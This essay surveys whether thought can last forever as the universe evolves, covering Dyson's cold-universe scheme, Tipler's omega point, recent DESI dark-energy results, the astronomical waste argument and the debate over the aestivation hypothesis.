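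The same strategy works whenever the minimum temperature approaches zero, however slowly. A society can wait to have its nth thought until a thought takes 1/n^2 as much energy as it does now, and the whole infinite series will then take less than twice the energy of one thought today. If alarm clocks and memory can be made to last, endless thought therefore depends on whether the temperature of the universe has a lower limit above zero.

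In these quintessence models, w approaches -1 as the field rolls more slowly. The universe therefore looks more and more like one with a cosmological constant, but its temperature still goes to zero.

If w is below -1, the prospects are worse than with a cosmological constant. Dark energy of this kind, called phantom energy, grows denser as space expands. In the simplest models it eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what cosmologists call the Big Rip. Krauss and Starkman note that the horizon's temperature would rise, so a civilization would do better to think early than to wait.

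### Thinking faster before the end

Life in a collapsing universe has a finite amount of time, but it could still have infinitely many thoughts if its thinking sped up quickly enough. This might be possible because the universe heats up as it shrinks and, under the scaling hypothesis, hotter creatures think faster.

Dyson checked this in 1979 for a universe that collapses evenly. With τ for the time remaining, the temperature of the background radiation rises as τ^(-2/3). For a society that stays close to that temperature, the two totals up to the end are

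thoughts ∝ ∫ τ^(-2/3) dτ, which is finite

energy ∝ ∫ τ^(-4/3) dτ, which is infinite

In a closed universe, the society would use infinite energy to think only a finite number of thoughts. It could think infinitely many by running much hotter than its surroundings, but that would also take infinite energy. No schedule avoids this, because doubling the speed of thought quadruples the power. Dyson wrote that he returned "with a feeling of relief" to the open universe. His only hope for a closed universe was that intelligent life might break it open by moving matter and energy on a cosmic scale, so that part of it would expand forever. He did not know whether that was possible.

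A collapsing universe has an ever-growing supply of energy, since light gains energy as space shrinks. But if it collapses at the same rate in every direction, the whole sky is equally hot, so no engine could use that energy.

Frank Tipler's omega point, set out most fully in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), depends on an uneven collapse. If the universe shrinks faster along one direction than another, light from that direction is hotter, and an engine can run on the difference. Barrow and Hervik's later engine for an expanding universe works on the same principle, but the unevenness fades as the universe expands. In a collapse, the energy density of the unevenness rises as the inverse sixth power of the universe's size, compared with the inverse fourth power for radiation, so the usable energy has no upper limit.

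Life in different regions would also have to stay in contact. In an even collapse, distant regions lose touch because time runs out before light can cross the universe, but in an uneven one light can cross along a direction that has shrunk enough. Tipler proposed that life would spread through the whole universe and steer the collapse so that first one direction and then another became short enough for light to cross, repeatedly and without end. He thought this feasible because the collapse is chaotic, so small early pushes have large effects later. The universe would end in a state he called the omega point, where signals from every part of it had come together.

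| | Dyson's scheme | Tipler's omega point |
|---|---|---|
| Physical time | Infinite | Finite |
| Energy used | Finite | Infinite |
| Temperature | Falls towards zero | Rises without limit |
| Speed of thought | Slows towards zero | Rises without limit |
| What life has to do | Sleep for a growing share of the time | Fill the universe and steer its collapse |

Both schemes require infinitely many thoughts to occur under conditions that nobody has tested, but Tipler's conditions are much further from known physics. About 10^-43 seconds before the end, gravity and quantum effects become equally important, and physicists have no accepted theory of what happens from then on. Only a finite number of thoughts can take place before that moment, so an infinite total depends on what comes after it. Atoms and then nuclei would have broken up long before, so Tipler's thinkers would have to be made of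 something that could survive. Dyson's society also faces unsolved engineering problems, but the laws that govern cold dust are well known.

Tipler also argued that the minds at the omega point would use their unlimited computing power to bring everyone who ever lived back to life in a simulation. He identified the omega point with God and described theology as a branch of physics. According to Vidal, the cosmologist George Ellis called the book a "masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a 1994 review. Vidal found it inspiring as theology but unsound as science. These criticisms mostly concern the religious claims, and rejecting those claims doesn't settle whether an uneven collapse allows infinite computation.

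In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch set the theology aside but kept the idea that a universe finite in space and time could still provide unlimited memory, energy and computing steps. He wanted such a universe because he believed that, as a principle of nature, a computer can simulate any physically possible environment. In its strongest form, this principle requires unlimited computation. The argument is only as strong as the principle, and a universe that allowed only finitely many computations would be evidence against its strongest form.

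A year later, astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and Vidal concludes that this refutes the omega point's core assumption. Tipler answered that life could end the acceleration. He argued that converting ordinary matter entirely into energy would alter the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, in a way that cancels the cosmological constant. Nobody has observed that kind of conversion. Life would presumably also have to do this throughout the universe, but the acceleration is putting most of the universe permanently out of reach.

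The universe might still collapse without any help if dark energy changes enough, but Vaas doubts that this would make Tipler's scenario possible. If dark energy is a uniform property of space, life cannot gather or move it as it could matter, and may be unable to make the collapse uneven in the right way. A field like quintessence could also prevent the contact between all parts of the universe that Tipler's scenario requires. That contact depends on the shrinking directions changing places near the end of the collapse, and Vladimir Belinski and Isaak Khalatnikov showed in 1973 that a simple field of this type stops those changes.

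### Is dark energy weakening?

For two decades after the discovery, the measurements fitted a cosmological constant. In 2006, Vaas put w between -1.2 and -0.8, with no sign of change over time.

In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. When they combined their map with measurements of the cosmic background radiation, a changing w fitted the data better than a cosmological constant, at a significance of 3.1 sigma. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 500 tries. When they added data on supernovae (exploding stars), the significance was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues they used. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

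The highest figure, 4.2 sigma, came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernova catalogue, which the cosmologist George Efstathiou had already questioned in 2024. Comparing it with another catalogue, he found a mismatch of about 4% between the brightness of nearby and distant supernovae, and argued that an error of this size could look like changing dark energy. The survey's team replied that improvements in their analysis explained most of the difference. But when they later recalibrated their supernovae, the figure fell to 3.2 sigma. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and part of it depends on measuring supernova brightness to within a few percent.

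Even if dark energy is weakening, whether thought could go on forever depends on how its density changes in the future. The density might level off at a lower value. The de Sitter temperature varies as the square root of the density, so if the density settled at a hundredth of today's, the minimum temperature would be a tenth of what it would be at today's density. Each unit of energy would be enough for ten times as many thoughts, but the total would still be finite. If the density instead fell towards zero, Dyson's scheme could work. If it became negative, the universe would collapse and Dyson's scheme would fail, while Tipler's would still need the right kind of collapse.

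The DESI team's formula can't be used to determine which of these outcomes will happen. In it, w changes linearly with the width of the universe, which is convenient for summarizing the past but unreliable for predicting the future. With the values that gave 4.2 sigma, w would pass 1 by the time the universe was about three times its present width, which is impossible for an ordinary quintessence field.

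Predictions of a collapse therefore depend on the model used. Stanford University's *'Runaway universe' may collapse in 10 billion years* (2002) publicized one set of models, but in 2006 Vaas reported that measurements ruled out a collapse for at least 25 billion years. In 2025 Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted the DESI results with a model in which the energy of a very light field currently outweighs a negative cosmological constant. In their model the universe starts to shrink in about 11 billion years and ends in about 20 billion. In other models that fit the same data, the universe expands forever.

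Better measurements could rule out a cosmological constant by showing that w differs from -1, but as Vaas points out, they could never prove that w is exactly -1, because every measurement has some error. If w stays at -1 forever, only finitely many thoughts are possible, while a w that stayed at -0.9999 forever would allow infinitely many. So if measurements keep getting closer to -1, we could distinguish these two cases only with a theory of what dark energy is.

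## What did Extropians and the astronomical waste argument take from Dyson?

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human lifespan and intelligence far beyond their present limits. Their movement formed in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians, devoted to fighting entropy and "the inevitable heat death of the universe".

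Dyson's calculation would have suited that fight, especially before the discovery in 1998 that the expansion was accelerating. But the Extropians' founding document, More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996), hardly uses it. In it, More looks forward to "advancing without end" and quotes Dyson once: "Humanity looks to me like a magnificent beginning but not the final word." That remark is about what people may become, not energy or cooling. The reading list includes Dyson's popular book *Infinite in All Directions*, but the document never mentions heat death, "Time Without End" or Tipler. More's answer to limited resources is that markets encourage conservation and substitution, and that moving into space will supply far more energy, neither of which would help in a universe with no usable energy left.

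Other evidence shows that people in the movement knew this literature. The ninth issue of *Extropy* included a review of *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, by John Barrow and Tipler. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has the text of Dyson's paper on his website, in a folder called "Omega". None of this shows that the Extropians based their optimism on Dyson's physics.

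Dyson opened his 2001 essay by praising Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a book about transhumanists and their ideas that is also on More's list. He took from it Hans Moravec's idea of copying a mind into a computer, and used such a mind as his example of digital life, which he agreed could not last forever. He had no wish to try it himself, and he thought that if human brains are partly analog, the copy might lose some of our "finer feelings".

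### The price of a century's delay

Dyson's influence is easier to document in the argument about astronomical waste. In *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, Walker (2002), the editor of a transhumanist journal, told the Extropians' mailing list in June 2002 about the first two papers of an online symposium, one by the astronomer Milan Ćirković and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both papers start from the idea that stars are giving off energy that a spacefaring civilization could be using. Ćirković cites Dyson repeatedly, while Bostrom cites Ćirković but not Dyson.

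Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that its stars are about 10^12 times as bright as the Sun and that a civilization could use a tenth of their light. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit for today's background temperature, a century of that light could process about 5 × 10^69 bits. Ćirković divided this by Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits for the complexity of a human being to get about 5 × 10^46. Bostrom reports the result as at least 10^46 human lives lost per century.

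This appears to confuse seconds of life with whole lives. Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits covers only one moment of consciousness, about a second, so dividing by it gives seconds of life. Dividing again by the 2.5 × 10^9 seconds in an 80-year life gives a loss of about 2 × 10^37 lives per century.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) wanted a lower bound that did not assume every bit of lost entropy could be used. He counted 10^13 stars in the supercluster and used an earlier estimate that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain needs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so the supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated people at once. Each century of delay therefore loses about that many lives, or roughly 10^29 per second, which is within a factor of ten of Ćirković's figure once the units are corrected. For readers who doubt that a simulation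 can be a person, Bostrom also counted biological humans. At 10 billion per star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

These losses matter morally only if the lives would be worth living, their value adds up across people, and a life in the distant future counts for about as much as one now. Bostrom argues that weaker versions of the last two conditions would be enough, as long as a significant part of what is good adds up in this way.

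Ćirković concluded that colonization should start early, but Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might change the starting date by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long. The conclusion is less clear for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, because fast progress might also keep those people alive long enough to benefit.

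According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

### Would anything be wasted if thought never ended?

In Dyson's scheme, the energy the Sun radiates in a few hours is enough for humanity to think forever. Even if the stars had burned nearly all their fuel, the remainder would supply energy for infinitely many thoughts. The total would therefore still be infinite after subtracting the 10^38 lives that the astronomical waste argument counts as lost for each century colonization is delayed.

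Ćirković illustrated this with a story. A civilization believes that its universe will keep cooling forever, and its own equivalent of Dyson works out that it can survive indefinitely, so nobody feels any urgency. Then astronomers discover a cosmological constant, which makes the number of future experiences finite, and the civilization has to start colonizing early. Ćirković thought humanity was in the middle of a similar discovery.

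Even in the infinite case, however, burning the stars is wasteful if we rank futures by their running totals of thoughts. Dyson's scheme needs energy in proportion to the society's complexity, so a civilization that has lost half its energy can support only half as many people forever. Both totals are infinite, but the larger civilization has had more thoughts by any given date.

Suppose two societies have exactly the same endless series of thoughts, but one goes through it more slowly. That way of ranking puts the slower society behind at every date, even though it never misses a thought. Whether it is worse off depends on whether the timing of a thought matters in itself, which Dyson's physics cannot settle.

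Infinite totals also create a problem for Bostrom's case for safety. If survival has infinite value, any nonzero chance of it has infinite expected value, so a 1% chance is worth as much as a 99% chance. Bostrom knew of the problem and set infinite populations aside in a footnote. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that decisions never involve infinite value, because known physics puts only a finite amount of matter and computation within reach. They add that if infinite value were possible, any finite achievement would be a "nil fraction" of it.

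With a cosmological constant these puzzles disappear, because the total number of thoughts is finite and wasting energy reduces it. But the number of thoughts lost per joule depends on how cold the universe will be when someone would have used the energy.

### Sleeping through the warm era

Ćirković returned to the subject with Sandberg and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that advanced civilizations would collect resources early and then sleep until the universe is cold. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. It might explain why we see no aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. They describe their work as very much based on the line of research Dyson started. But Dyson's society hibernates repeatedly so that its radiator can shed waste heat, while an aestivating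 civilization sleeps once, to get more computation from its energy.

The gain follows from Landauer's principle. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. At the de Sitter temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10^-30 kelvin, the minimum is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so a joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits. They estimate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used then, could power more computing than the observable universe could today. Reaching that temperature would take about 1.4 trillion years. Reversible computing could avoid many erasures, but a civilization would still have to erase bits to correct errors.

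In practice the gain would be much smaller. At the de Sitter temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors. The cosmic background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would multiply the amount of computing possible by 3 × 10^8, which is still a strong reason to wait.

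Their figures also change the estimated size of the waste. A star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its whole life. If a future civilization could convert the rest into energy, it would lose less than a thousandth of its supply by letting every star burn out. By that measure, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save more energy, in expectation, than all the starlight there will ever be. However, a civilization that delays also loses galaxies, because the expansion keeps carrying them out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues say that the prospect of so much later computation strengthens the case for reducing risks now.

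The idea explains the Fermi paradox only if civilizations arose long before ours, spread widely, stayed coordinated, defended their territory while they slept, and are hard to see. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for signs that something is preventing matter from escaping into intergalactic space. A civilization that wanted to save as much mass as possible would also stop galaxies from colliding. That would be very visible, and astronomers haven't seen it.

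### No penalty for starting early

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilization can start computing now and lose nothing later. Bennett helped found the physics of computation. Sandberg had confirmed to the three that they had summarized his argument fairly.

Erasing a bit moves entropy out of a memory and into something else, so a civilization that erases bits uses up room for entropy. Physicists call this room negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature. Landauer's formula includes temperature because it describes moving entropy into a heat bath, such as the background radiation, that already has as much entropy as its energy allows and can take in more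 only by absorbing heat.

Bennett and colleagues built a simple model in which waiting does help. It has a memory full of random bits, an energy store that can't absorb entropy, and the sky as a heat bath. All the entropy has to go into the sky, so erasing the bits takes less energy when the sky is colder.

Real matter can absorb more entropy. An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the work needed to erase a memory and move the memory's entropy into the cooler body, until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits this erases depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full of matter at unequal temperatures.

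Computing in this way also preserves the benefit of a colder sky, because the energy stays in the two bodies as heat. Once everything within reach is at one temperature, a civilization can use only the difference between its matter and the sky. At that point waiting pays. A body with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, cooling to the temperature T of the sky, can power the erasure of

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T - 1 - ln(T_R/T))

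bits. For a body at 300 kelvin, the second bracket is about 94 under today's sky and about 10^32 at the de Sitter temperature. The rebuttal thus arrives at the same factor of 10^30, but only for this last stage. If T could fall all the way to zero, as in Dyson's universe, N would grow without limit.

Bennett and colleagues suggest that a civilization could postpone even this stage by trapping some of the background radiation in an insulated container and using it as another cold body. Entropy stored there stays under the civilization's control instead of being lost to the sky. They conclude that waiting is worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then it has good reason to expand and be active, so the hypothesis no longer explains why we see no aliens.

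Robin Hanson, the economist among the three, wrote in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that negentropy has no "penalty for early withdrawal". Running a computer slowly saves negentropy because each operation wastes less, which is a reason to start as soon as possible.

Sandberg and his co-authors seem not to have published a reply. In their original paper, they did allow that a civilization could erase information using an ordered store of something other than energy, but they presumed that making such a store would take work unless nature provided one. The rebuttal is, in effect, that nature provides many.

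One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that every real container leaks, so some of the entropy would escape into a sky that is still warm and reduce the gain from waiting. This is a fair point about engineering, but sleeping civilizations would also have to keep their own stores from leaking for hundreds of billions of years.

Another reader asked about using a giant black hole as a heat sink, an idea Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-17 kelvin and will stay colder than the cosmic background for another 520 billion years. In principle, using it to erase a bit would take some 5 × 10^16 times less energy than erasing one at today's background temperature, without waiting for the universe to cool. But heat radiation that cold has a typical wavelength several times the width of the black hole, so the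 black hole would absorb it very slowly.

Both sides treat the sky as an unlimited heat bath. Bennett and colleagues warn that a finite region contains only a finite number of background photons, which could invalidate both their own argument and the one they criticize.
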